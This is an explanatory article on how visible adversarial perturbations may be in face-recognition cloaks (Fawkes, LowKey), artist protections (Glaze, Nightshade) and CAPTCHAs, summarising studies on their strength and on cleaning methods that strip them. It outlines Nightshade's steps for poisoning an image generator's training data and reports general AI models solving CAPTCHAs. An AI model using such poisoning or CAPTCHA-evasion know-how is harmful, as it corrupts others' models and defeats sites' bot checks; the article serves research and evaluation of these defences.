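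Some early users could see the changes Fawkes made. For *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, a New York Times report carried by ABS-CBN News in August 2020, the reporter asked the team to cloak some family pictures. In the results, she looked ghoulish, her three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair, and her husband appeared to have a black eye. Shan had used the most extreme setting to make sure the cloaks worked. Ben Zhao, one of the professors on the project, added that the target is usually someone of the opposite sex, so "women get mustaches, and guys get extra eyelashes or eye shadow." According to the University of Chicago's computer science department, the team soon updated the software to prevent such distortions.

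The setting mattered because a more visible cloak protects better. When Shan and colleagues gave the tracker a model with much more training against small changes than the user's model had, protection fell to 64%. Raising the DSSIM budget above 0.01 brought protection back to 100%, and they suggest that users who care a lot about privacy could accept the more visible cloak.

### LowKey puts a price on visibility

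Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, present a rival tool that also alters photographs before the user posts them. It assumes a different kind of recognition system, one that does not train on each person's pictures. The system keeps a gallery of named photographs, runs a new photograph through a fixed feature extractor and returns the closest entries in the gallery. LowKey therefore has no target person. It only pushes the features of each gallery photograph away from where they started:

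maximise D(x, x′) − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered photograph, and D is the distance between its features and the original's, averaged over four networks, with and without blurring x′. LPIPS measures the visible change, and α, set at 0.05, is the weight given to that change. Fawkes limits visible change, whereas LowKey's requirement is almost by definition one of quality, because LowKey will make a photograph look worse whenever the gain in protection outweighs the weighted visible change.

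Cherepanova and colleagues compared the tools on a public collection of celebrity photographs, cloaking the gallery pictures of 100 people. They counted how often each service recognised new photographs of those people. For Amazon, they also counted it as a success if the right person appeared among the 50 closest pictures, since police often work from a list of suspects.

| Gallery photographs | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, among 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
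|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes does far worse in the Amazon test than in its own paper. The gallery in the Amazon test included a million extra pictures of other people, and Cherepanova and colleagues criticise the earlier test for using a gallery of 50 pictures.

Cherepanova and colleagues describe both tools' changes as noticeable. Fawkes adds marks such as moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey changes the skin's texture and leaves spots on it. When they raised α to 0.08 to make LowKey's changes fainter, Amazon's system found the right person among the 50 closest pictures 17.2% of the time instead of 2.4%, and Microsoft's recognition rate rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. On full-size photographs, which are harder to protect, Amazon's 50-picture rate was 94.5% with the faintest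 version of LowKey and 32.5% with the strongest.

The limit on visible change therefore reduces how much protection cloaking can give, whereas it did not constrain the publishers who evaded ad blockers. People who cloak their photographs give up real protection to look better. Cherepanova and colleagues released their tool even though they suspect that nobody can fool the best recognition systems without visible changes.

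### Friends, trackers and detectors

Most people who see a cloaked portrait are friends, relatives and website visitors, who have no reason to report the cloak to Clearview. *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey by members of the Fawkes team, gives the example of someone with a headshot on a personal website who wants visitors to recognise the face but companies to be unable to use it. The survey justifies small changes by citing research showing that people are more likely to adopt privacy tools that have few drawbacks. *FoggySight* (2020), which describes another cloaking scheme, also aims to keep people's photographs useful to them. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, quotes a description of the choice as a trade-off between what a computer can detect and "what bothers the human eye".

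People use visible alternatives when the portrait matters less to them. Biometric Update's *Researchers say they can thwart biometric face scrapers* mentions a proposal to cover uploaded faces with an emoji. That works very well for a bystander in the background of a holiday photograph but is useless for a profile picture. Wenger and colleagues list make-up, patterned T-shirts, stickers on hats, and software that replaces a face with an artificial one. They note that the clothing can look bizarre and that the artificial faces often have a different shape, skin tone or hair colour, which makes the pictures poor for sharing or for keeping memories.

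The tracker has a reason to act against cloaks, but it handles too many photographs for people to examine each one, so it relies on software. Shan and colleagues worried that crude tampering would alert the tracker and lead it to develop countermeasures, so they tested whether software could detect cloaked photographs by their features. It did, because the features of cloaked photographs were unusually close to the target's. Stopping the search earlier, when a photograph still had 20% of the original distance to go, solved this, and protection stayed at 100%. A second detector looked for people whose photographs fell into two separate clusters, one cloaked and one not. Choosing a target less different from the person being cloaked defeated it. Neither remedy made the cloak harder for a person to see.

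Software can also easily detect changes that people barely notice. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on cloaked and uncloaked photographs of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the photographs altered by Fawkes and LowKey, and 99.8% of those it flagged were altered. The tracker can discard these and keep any clean ones. Users who have cloaked every picture still get what they wanted, because the tracker has none left to use, so detection does the most harm to people who have cloaked only some of their pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the police might take an interest in anyone whose cloaks they detect.

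### A posted photograph cannot change

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who include Florian Tramèr of the ad-blocking study, make the more basic objection that the user acts first. They credit Gilmer and colleagues with showing that researchers often neglect the order in which the two sides act. Once a tracker has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't improve the cloak, but the tracker can choose its model at any later date. The tracker keeps this second-mover advantage for as long as the user's face stays recognisable, and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

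It is hard for a cloak to keep working for years. If it had a hypothetical 80% chance of working against each year's new models, its chance of lasting ten years would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

To test the argument, the researchers used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one celebrity cloaked every picture they had "posted", using the strongest setting, and a model then tried to identify that person in new, unaltered pictures. A standard model misidentified 8% of the pictures of unprotected people and between 55% and 77% of the pictures of people who had used the cloaking tools.

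They then let the tracker adapt. Anyone can download Fawkes or use LowKey's website, so the tracker can cloak pictures of people it already knows and train its feature extractor to treat the cloaked and uncloaked versions alike. The researchers did this with half of the celebrities. Afterwards, the model made no more errors on people who used cloaks than on anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the paper, puts the error rate at 5–8%.

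A tracker can also wait for a feature extractor that the cloak doesn't fool. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one of the feature extractors tested, the one it had been built to fool. Version 1.0, from April 2021, worked on several others but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. Nobody was known to be using CLIP for face recognition, so that result mainly shows what a tracker could do.

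Updating Fawkes does not protect old photographs. When a user had cloaked half their pictures with the first version and half with version 1.0, one model had an error rate of just 6%, even though version 1.0 alone could fool it completely. The tracker needs only the pictures it can already read. A single uncloaked photograph can also undo much of the protection, because a system that looks for the closest match needs only one good match. Most people had posted many uncloaked photographs before cloaking tools existed.

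The experiments were limited to photographs from curated collections, already cropped and aligned, and only one person at a time used a cloak. The researchers also counted only the closest match, which makes cloaks look more effective, because the police may be content with a list of 50 possible matches.

A heavier, more visible cloak may last longer, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already used the tools at full strength, and a tracker can train on heavy cloaks as easily as on light ones. The cloak also has to leave the portrait useful, which limits how heavy it can be. If friends can still recognise the face, the picture contains enough information to identify it, and a good enough model should eventually be able to use that information. Covering the face with an emoji leaves much less of that information in the picture.

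By contrast, someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera can respond to a recognition system that is already in place. Tramèr told The Chicago Maroon that a traveller who knows an airport uses face recognition can bring a better mask every year.

### The developers' reply

Before Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published their tests, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had made similar objections. He said that billions of unaltered photographs were already online and that his company could use cloaked ones to improve its system. According to UChicago CS, Zhao replied that training on cloaked pictures would corrupt Clearview's model because Clearview would not know which ones were cloaked, and that each user's cloaked pictures would in time outnumber the old ones. The later detector largely answers Zhao's first point. His second is weak against a system that needs only one good match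 among many bad ones.

Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan, who led the project, responded to Tramèr's criticisms in The Chicago Maroon. They agreed that some new model would always defeat their latest cloak, and said that press coverage had led people to expect too much. They defended the tool by saying "we're increasing the costs for an attacker", meaning the tracker. The Fawkes paper had already said that the tool was not future-proof.

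Making face recognition harder is a reasonable aim, but cloaks seem to add little difficulty. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a model that was more resistant to cloaks but ran only when MagFace was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combination resisted cloaks and was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on ordinary pictures. The researchers conclude that people need laws against this use of their photographs, and warn that some will trust the cloak and post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

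### Newer tools

Fawkes is still available. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that its developers last updated it in May 2022, by which time people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times. In early 2021, the developers had found signs that Microsoft's service was training against Fawkes, and issued a fix. BGR also says the changes are visible when a cloaked picture is compared with the original, but few of a user's friends could make that comparison. The downloads show that many people were interested in cloaking, but not how many kept using it after seeing the results.

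Researchers are still looking for cloaks that protect better and look better. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduces FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. It generates a varied set of artificial pictures of that person and uses them to learn a single mask that the user can add to any later photograph. The paper reports that, in tests on ten recognition models, FaceCloak protected better than 29 other methods while keeping good visual quality. A reusable mask is convenient, but the user still has to choose it before the tracker chooses a model.

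*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) proposes more varied cloaks to counter a "dynamic" recognition strategy. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) deals with ordinary image processing. Cloaking tools usually work at one fixed picture size, and earlier research found that turning pictures grey, compressing them or resizing them removes much of the protection. Shan and colleagues found that blurring and compression could not weaken Fawkes much without also harming recognition, so results from one tool do not apply to all of them. A tracker has to crop and resize faces anyway, and may remove a delicate cloak without detecting it.

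Some researchers have stopped trying to hide the change. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) designs patterns for people to paint on their faces, with one pattern meant to work for everyone. The patterns worked very well against convolutional networks, the older kind of image model, but had mixed results against newer vision transformers. Anyone nearby can see the paint, but wearers can switch patterns when one stops working, which people can't do with cloaked photographs they have already posted.

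### Who would act on a visible cloak?

People see a cloaked portrait long before a tracker tries to use it. At strong settings, they can notice a moustache or blotchy skin without having the original, because they know the face. Users often have no easier way to post a recognisable portrait while keeping it out of a tracker's model. Three of the four answers therefore suggest a need for stealth. The fourth does not, because the people who look at the picture don't want to defeat the cloak, and the tracker, who does, relies on software. Face cloaking instead has a quality requirement, which is strict enough that users give up a good deal of protection to look good.

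Someone who submitted a cloaked photograph for an official document would need the clerk not to notice the cloak. Wenger and colleagues report that the FBI can search the faces of nearly 200 million US residents, largely through driving-licence photographs, and cloaking pictures on social media doesn't affect those photographs. If someone submitted a cloaked photograph for a new licence, a clerk would see it before it entered the database, could refuse it, and might have the applicant at the counter for comparison. The photograph would only have to pass for an ordinary picture of the applicant, though.

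## How visible may an artist's protection be?

Visible marks are a bigger problem for a professional artist than for someone with a cloaked profile photograph, because an artist's online portfolio brings in commissions. In September 2022, artists asked the Chicago team behind Fawkes for help against image generators that copied their styles. In response, the team released Glaze, a free tool that cloaks artworks, in March 2023.

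### How a forger copies a style

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description. It can imitate a famous painter if the description includes the painter's name, because its training data contain many pictures labelled with that name. To imitate someone less famous, a forger has to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of new pictures.

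*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The forger downloads as few as 20 of the artist's works, gives each a caption that includes the artist's name, and trains the model on the captioned pictures. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model then associates the name with the style and can produce new pictures of any subject in that style. In one early case, a Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

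### How Glaze alters an artwork

Like a face recogniser, an image generator turns each picture into a list of features. But a face recogniser's features mainly describe whose face it is, while an image generator's also describe objects, layout and colours. A cloak that pushes all of these features at once spends most of its perturbation budget on things unrelated to style. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes and LowKey gave artists little protection for this reason, even with highly visible cloaks. Glaze instead concentrates on style, in three steps:

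1. It chooses a distant target style, T. The software compares the average features of the artist's work with those of many other styles, and picks at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance.
2. It makes a style-transferred copy of each artwork, x. An existing model repaints x in the target style but keeps the subject and composition. This copy is Ω(x, T).
3. It searches for a cloak, δ, that shifts the artwork's features towards those of the copy.

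The search in the third step is

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) subject to |δ| < p

The symbols mean the same as for Fawkes, except that LPIPS now measures the visible change, |δ|, which must stay below the budget p. Since the artwork and the copy show the same scene, their features differ mostly in style, so that is what the cloak changes. In practice, the software minimises

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

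where α sets the penalty for exceeding the budget. Unlike LowKey, Glaze ignores visible change until it exceeds p.

A partial shift in features can still protect an artist, because an image generator's output changes gradually, whereas a face recogniser either gives the right name or doesn't. If the model learns a style halfway between a realistic portrait and Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, its pictures may be no use to a forger.

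### What artists were willing to post

Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists three randomly chosen artworks, each beside its cloaked version, and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. Artists also compared a forger's imitations with the victim's real work and rated whether Glaze had prevented the mimicry.

| LPIPS budget (p) | Artists willing to post the cloaked work | Artists who rated the protection successful |
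|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cloak) | – | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | More than 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | – | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | 32.8% | 96.1% |

The changes at p = 0.2 are plainly visible, yet almost a third of the artists would have accepted them. More than 80% said they already used watermarks or low-resolution copies, which spoil a picture more obviously than these changes do. One artist wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

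The 92% figure measures how many artists accepted the cloak, not how many failed to notice it. The artists had the original in front of them, so some of those who said yes may have seen the change and found it acceptable. Making the cloak fainter, at p = 0.03, raised acceptance by only about two percentage points, so most of those who refused at 0.05 presumably disliked any alteration or had some other objection.

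In this test, artists would have gained very little protection by accepting more visible damage. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 improved rated protection by less than three percentage points, but reduced the share of artists willing to post their cloaked work by about 60 points. If those willing to post are as well protected as everyone else, about 86% of artists would both post cloaked work and be protected at a budget of 0.05, compared with 32% at 0.2.

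The artists were recruited mainly through professional networks, at a time when many were campaigning against AI art, so they may have been unusually willing to accept a cloak. Their answers were also only statements of intent, although more than 740,000 downloads of the tool by June 2023 suggest real interest. Shan and colleagues did not ask the people who commission art, whose opinion of a cloaked portfolio matters most to an artist's income.

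### Does the forger have to be unaware?

Most people who look at an artist's portfolio are clients and admirers with no reason to defeat the cloak. A forger has a reason to, and can easily inspect 20 pictures by eye, while a company that collects billions of faces can't check each one that way. A forger who notices ripples in a plain sky may look for uncloaked pictures or try to clean the ones they have. But a suspicious forger can clean every picture even if none looks altered, so hiding the cloak from people gives the artist little protection.

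Artists may even want forgers to know that a picture is cloaked. Karla Ortiz, an artist who worked with the Glaze team, publicly presented a painting as the first released under Glaze's protection. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the team suggests that using Glaze probably counts as an explicit refusal to let others train on a picture, and asks whether removing the cloak might break a US law against circumventing technical protections for copyrighted work. An artist who wanted to rely on that argument would have a reason to announce the cloak. The cloak therefore has to preserve the picture's quality, and how strictly depends on the artist.

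### Nightshade and the people who collect training data

Glaze is meant to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on one artist's work. The same laboratory made Nightshade to deter companies that train general models on pictures they have taken from the web without permission. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe how to spoil a model's idea of a common concept such as "dog":

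1. Collect real photographs of dogs with captions that are clearly about dogs.
2. Choose an unrelated concept, such as "cat", and have an image generator produce typical pictures of it.
3. Alter each dog photograph until its features resemble those of a cat picture, while keeping the LPIPS distance below 0.07.

People still see a dog in each altered picture, but a model that trains on enough of them draws cats when asked for dogs. The damage spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". About 100 altered pictures were enough in the tests, whereas putting dog captions on cat pictures took 500 to 1,000. When the researchers attacked 250 concepts at once, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than an image generator from 2017, even on general measures of quality.

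The attack needs few pictures because each concept makes up only a small part of the training data. The word "dog", for example, appears with about 0.1% of the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection. But the researchers used smaller sets, training models on at most a million pictures or updating existing models with 100,000 new ones. They found that the attack needed about 2% as many altered pictures as there were clean pictures related to the concept. At that rate, spoiling "dog" in a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take at least 12,000 altered pictures.

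Nightshade aims, among other things, to avoid detection by both people and software. Avoiding detection by people seems unnecessary for the attack the paper describes. Shan and colleagues note that people who assemble collections of training pictures check very little, and mostly use software to remove pictures whose captions are too short or don't fit. Nobody looks through 600 million pictures by hand. Someone might inspect a smaller, carefully chosen collection, but they would have no originals for comparison, so the altered pictures would only need to be non-suspicious.

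Automatic filters are a more serious obstacle. A filter that checked whether pictures matched their captions caught 89% of the mislabelled cat pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pictures. Removing the pictures it caught reduced the attack's success by less than four percentage points. Writing new captions with software also helped little, because the captioning model usually still recognised the dog.

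Whether Nightshade has to escape these filters depends on what the artist wants. Shan and colleagues point out that if a company detects the altered pictures and throws them out, Nightshade works as a "do-not-train" label. That is enough for an artist who only wants to be left out of the training data, and who could mark the pictures openly if companies respected the mark. If the artist wants to damage the model, the pictures must get past the software filters, but they still don't need to get past human curators.

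### Four ways to clean a picture

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested whether a forger could remove the protection. They used Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at settings meant to give the most protection. Mist is another tool for artists, while Anti-DreamBooth was meant to stop people from making fake pictures of a person. The researchers protected work by five historical and five living artists, then tried four ways to clean it:

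- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to hide the cloak.
- DiffPure has an image generator partly redraw the picture.
- Noisy Upscaling adds random noise and then runs an upscaler, a model that sharpens and enlarges pictures and that had learned to remove such noise.
- IMPRESS++ searches for a cleaned version that the image generator's own encoder can reproduce accurately.

For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cleaned pictures and used it to generate pictures of ten subjects. Five crowd workers compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. Some comparisons were about style and others about quality. The forger's success rate is the share of answers that favoured the picture made from cleaned work, so 50% means the tool gave no protection and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

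Noisy Upscaling was the best single method, with a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). The similarity matters because the Glaze team had objected that an earlier cleaning method, IMPRESS, worked mainly on famous painters whose styles the model had already learned.

Glaze often failed even when nobody cleaned the pictures. Raters preferred about 30% of the pictures made from glazed work over those made from unprotected work. The original Glaze results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software, which the artist can't control.

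A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best picture each time. This beat the model trained on unprotected work, but the comparison favors the forger, who gets four attempts against one. The raters were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that ordinary people's judgments still matter because they may buy art. The study tested the styles of only ten artists, so it gives a rough idea of average protection but little evidence of how protection varies between styles.

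### The Glaze team's reply

The researchers told the developers about their results before publication. In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that Noisy Upscaling removed much of the protection in version 1 and some in version 2.0. It objected that the method also destroys parts of the artwork, because the upscaler replaces many original pixels with guesses. Faces, textured paintings and high-contrast work are damaged most. The team later added that the researchers' code produced better pictures than its own first attempt to reproduce the method.

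The Glaze team released version 2.1 with changes intended to resist Noisy Upscaling. It also rejected what it took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. Virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and artists can update Glaze and cloak their pictures again.

The comparison with virus scanners is weak, because an updated Glaze, like an updated Fawkes, can't protect pictures that someone has already copied. The team's argument is stronger for new work, since many artists keep posting and some change their style over the years. A better cloak on their future pictures may be worth having.

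According to the Glaze website, the changes are more visible in styles with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The Glaze team replied that these styles are also more vulnerable to Noisy Upscaling. A cartoonist may therefore have to accept a more visible cloak than an oil painter and get less protection from it.

### Learning to recognise the tools

Researchers soon trained cleaning methods on the tools' own output. *GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024) ran 100,000 AI-generated artworks through various versions of Glaze, including 2.1, and trained a small model to predict the cloak so that it could be subtracted. Twenty volunteers then chose among imitations made from original, glazed and cleaned pictures. For Rembrandt, they chose imitations made from the cleaned pictures 43% of the time, from the originals 41% and from the glazed ones 16%. All three artists in the survey were long dead and famous,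 so the result is less informative about living artists.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to several tools. They used the public tools to make protected pictures and trained a model to recognise and remove the perturbations. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. According to the LightShed website, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total.

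Software can therefore easily detect Nightshade's changes to a picture even when people barely notice them. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that Glaze and Nightshade leave regular patterns that follow the contents of the picture. Artists who apply one tool after the other for extra safety make these patterns easier to detect. Detection also may not keep a picture out of the training data, because a company can use LightShed to remove the perturbation and then train on the picture.

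A company may not have to detect an artist's protection to overcome it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a more robust version of the encoder that turns pictures into features. It handled pictures altered by Glaze and Mist much better than the standard encoder did, and was more resistant to Nightshade during training.

### A general-purpose model and a short instruction

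By 2026 a forger no longer needed a specialised tool to remove an artist's protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". They tested six kinds of protection, including Mist but not Glaze.

In one test, a model was fine-tuned on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A classifier put Van Gogh's style in its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the resulting pictures. This rose to 48.2% when the paintings were cleaned with INSIGHT, a specialised tool, and to 74.6% when they were cleaned with FLUX, a general image model. But even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess only 4.1% of the time. The Glaze team had already warned that such classifiers are poor measures of mimicry.

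The researchers also asked people to judge pictures of cats generated from cleaned photographs. More than 80% of the time, raters thought the pictures made after cleaning with OpenAI's GPT-4o were better depictions of a cat than those made from unprotected photographs. GPT-4o also clearly beat Noisy Upscaling and LightShed, and LightShed did badly against Mist. This is weaker evidence about art than it seems, because a recognisable cat is not the same as a convincing copy of someone's style, and only 21 people took part in the two studies. Raters also showed no significant preference between pictures made from unprotected photographs and those made from Mist-protected photographs that nobody had cleaned, so Mist may have had little effect in this test even before cleaning.

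### Would a more visible cloak have survived?

Larger changes can help a good deal against a forger who doesn't clean the pictures. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six protection methods at nine strengths on 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if about half of the imitations would lose its style or be too distorted to use. When every artwork received the same method at the same strength, with an average LPIPS of 0.15, 17.8% of the artworks did not count as protected on one measure of style. Reducing that share to 10% required an average LPIPS of 0.225.

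If the two studies' LPIPS values are comparable, that is more than the 0.2 that only a third of the surveyed artists would accept. Artists' tolerance for visible change therefore limits how well their work can be protected in this study, although it hardly did in Glaze's own. Protection needs considerably less visible change when the method and strength are chosen separately for each artwork. Kang and colleagues' software, PATINA, makes these choices by predicting how hard each picture is to protect, and it reached the same 90% success rate at an average LPIPS of 0.110.

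More visible changes don't always protect an artist better. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compared ten methods on artworks with the same limit on pixel changes. The paper's own method, PDM, and the older MetaCloak were almost equally visible, with LPIPS distances of 0.164 and 0.165. Imitations of unprotected work scored 0.379 on a measure of how closely they matched the artist's style. MetaCloak reduced this score to 0.330, and PDM reduced it to 0.156. Weakening PDM until its LPIPS distance was 0.123 raised the score to 0.207, so an artist who tolerates more visible marks does gain some protection.

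Those gains largely disappear when the forger cleans the pictures. Kang and colleagues found that, after strong cleaning, no protection method kept many of the artworks safe at any strength they tested. Their strongest setting let each pixel value change by up to 18 steps out of 255, more than twice the usual limit of 8.

An appendix by Hönig and colleagues, republished by HackerNoon as *New Glaze 2.0 Tool Still Fails to Stop AI From Copying Artwork*, reports that Glaze 2.0 made more visible changes than its predecessor but protected no better against cleaning. Another of their appendices, republished as *Mist v2 Fails to Defend Against Robust Mimicry Methods Like Noisy Upscaling*, reports that the new Mist's changes were visible and also easy to remove. The Glaze test used the work of only one artist, whose cartoon style is probably among the hardest to protect.

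The deeper weakness is therefore that the artist has to move first, as with face cloaks. Hönig and colleagues' most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the protection tools came out, so the forger didn't even have to wait for new ones. Knowing the cleaning method in advance may not be enough either. Pleimling and colleagues built their own cleaning model into the design of two other kinds of protection, one for faces and one for tracing stolen pictures. Cleaning still defeated the face protection on 83% of the pictures they tried, and it removed the tracing marks almost completely.

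A bigger cloak also has to leave the style visible to admirers, so a good image model may be able to recover the style, just as it may recover a face that people can still recognise. Posting only a low-resolution copy instead withholds detail, which the forger can only guess at. But many of these experiments used pictures just 512 pixels square, so an artist would have to post a very small copy for this to make much difference.

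## Where does human perception enter attacks on CAPTCHAs?

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use them to stop bots from opening accounts in bulk, posting spam or copying pages. A CAPTCHA only has to work for a minute or two, unlike an artist's cloak, which has to keep working for years after someone downloads the picture.

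The term "CAPTCHA attack" is used for two activities. In one, a bot solves the test. In the other, the website's designer attacks the bot by adding adversarial perturbations to the picture so that the bot's model gives the wrong answer. People see an altered picture only in the second case.

### Solving the test

A bot that solves a CAPTCHA works out the answer from the screen and clicks or types it. It doesn't alter the picture, and nobody at the website looks at what it submits, so there is no change for a person to notice. The bot may still have to pass for human in other ways. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, also uses a program, not a person, to judge visitors by their browser, cookies and browsing history.

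Bots were already better than people at many CAPTCHAs several years ago. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles and colleagues, 2023), people answered 50–85% correctly and bots 85–100%. The bots were also faster, except on reCAPTCHA's picture grids, where both took about 18 seconds. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a bot that solved every challenge it faced, compared with 68–71% in earlier research. It needed about as many challenges as human users did to get through.

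Bots can now pass CAPTCHAs without special training or expensive equipment. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran free models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. The models solved only 58% of one type of challenge and 43.5% of the other, so the higher pass rate is presumably because a session can include several challenges.

General-purpose AI models can solve many CAPTCHAs too. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 read distorted text correctly every time. Opus 4.6 averaged 90% across ten kinds of test, including sliders and jigsaws. The agents did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the software also checked whether their clicks and drags were a plausible way to reach the answer.

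People are still better than models at solving some puzzles. In *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), people solved 94.1% of 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, and a small model trained for the task solved 71.7%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents new puzzles that leading agents solved less than 10% of the time, though similar agents solved older logic puzzles 80–100% of the time. The commercial models in these tests are no longer the newest.

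A bot doesn't need a high success rate if it can keep trying. At 10%, it would need ten attempts on average to pass once. Bot owners can also pay people to solve the tests, which costs very little and works no matter how hard the puzzles are for machines.

### Adding noise to stop the bot

Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, used adversarial examples to keep bots out. A visitor sees a large photograph with added noise and has to click whichever small picture in a set shows the same kind of object. The noise is meant to make a bot's image classifier misidentify the object in the photograph.

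The researchers first tried the one-step method behind the panda picture. It fooled their network 97.8% of the time, but a bot could often undo the effect with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from a small square around it. After filtering, the network correctly identified 60.81% of the photographs. Noise on black-and-white digits was even easier to remove, since turning each grey pixel black or white, whichever was closer, restored the right answer 97.6% of the time. This suggests that faint noise would do little to protect plain black letters on a white background.

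DeepCAPTCHA therefore tests its own noise against the filter:

1. It picks a wrong label at random, such as "tandem bicycle" for a photograph of a sheepdog.
2. It changes the photograph in small steps until the network gives that label with at least 80% confidence.
3. It applies the median filter. If the network now recognises the sheepdog, it increases the step size and returns to step 2.

Each change in the second step uses the panda formula, but with the wrong label in place of the correct one and a minus sign in front, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

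The researchers tested the result on 1,000 photographs. The median filter recovered none of the correct labels, as the method guarantees, and six other filters recovered at most 0.3%. Three other networks identified 56–61% of the unaltered photographs but at most 0.1% of the altered ones.

People did much better. The researchers recruited 472 of them online, and those who chose among 12 small pictures were right 86.67% of the time, taking 7.66 seconds on average. If a visitor has to pass two challenges in a row, and the results are independent, then

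person passes: 0.8667² ≈ 75%

bot guessing at random passes: (1/12)² ≈ 0.7%

The human figure is slightly better than it should be because the researchers discarded very slow answers and sessions with almost no correct answers. They also didn't test people on unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how many mistakes the noise caused.

### The visitor has to read it

Osadchy and colleagues wanted noise small enough for people to recognise the object. They acknowledge that their noise is more noticeable than that of earlier methods, because it has to survive filtering. This doesn't matter much, because a visitor who sees speckles in a picture of a sheepdog will still click on the matching dog to get into the website.

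The designer also chooses the photograph and discards the original after altering it, so visitors have nothing to compare the altered version with. The original has to stay secret because bots could use it to find the answer. Choosing the photograph gives the designer even more freedom than the content-preserving class of Gilmer and colleagues allows, because any photograph will do if people can tell what it shows.

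Designers of older text CAPTCHAs did not hide their changes. They overlapped the letters and covered them with lines and dots, limited only by whether people could still read the result. These distortions used to work quite well against general-purpose models. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o read 76.66% of the simplest text CAPTCHAs, but only 36.66% of those with both noise and overlapping letters. The perfect scores in the tests by Song and colleagues show how quickly that protection disappeared, and *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that current chat models read distorted text with little trouble.

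*A blessing in disguise* (2019) proposed adding adversarial perturbations to text CAPTCHAs as an alternative to adding more and more clutter. People and algorithms are sensitive to different distortions, so a designer could choose ones that confuse the algorithm but that people can read through.

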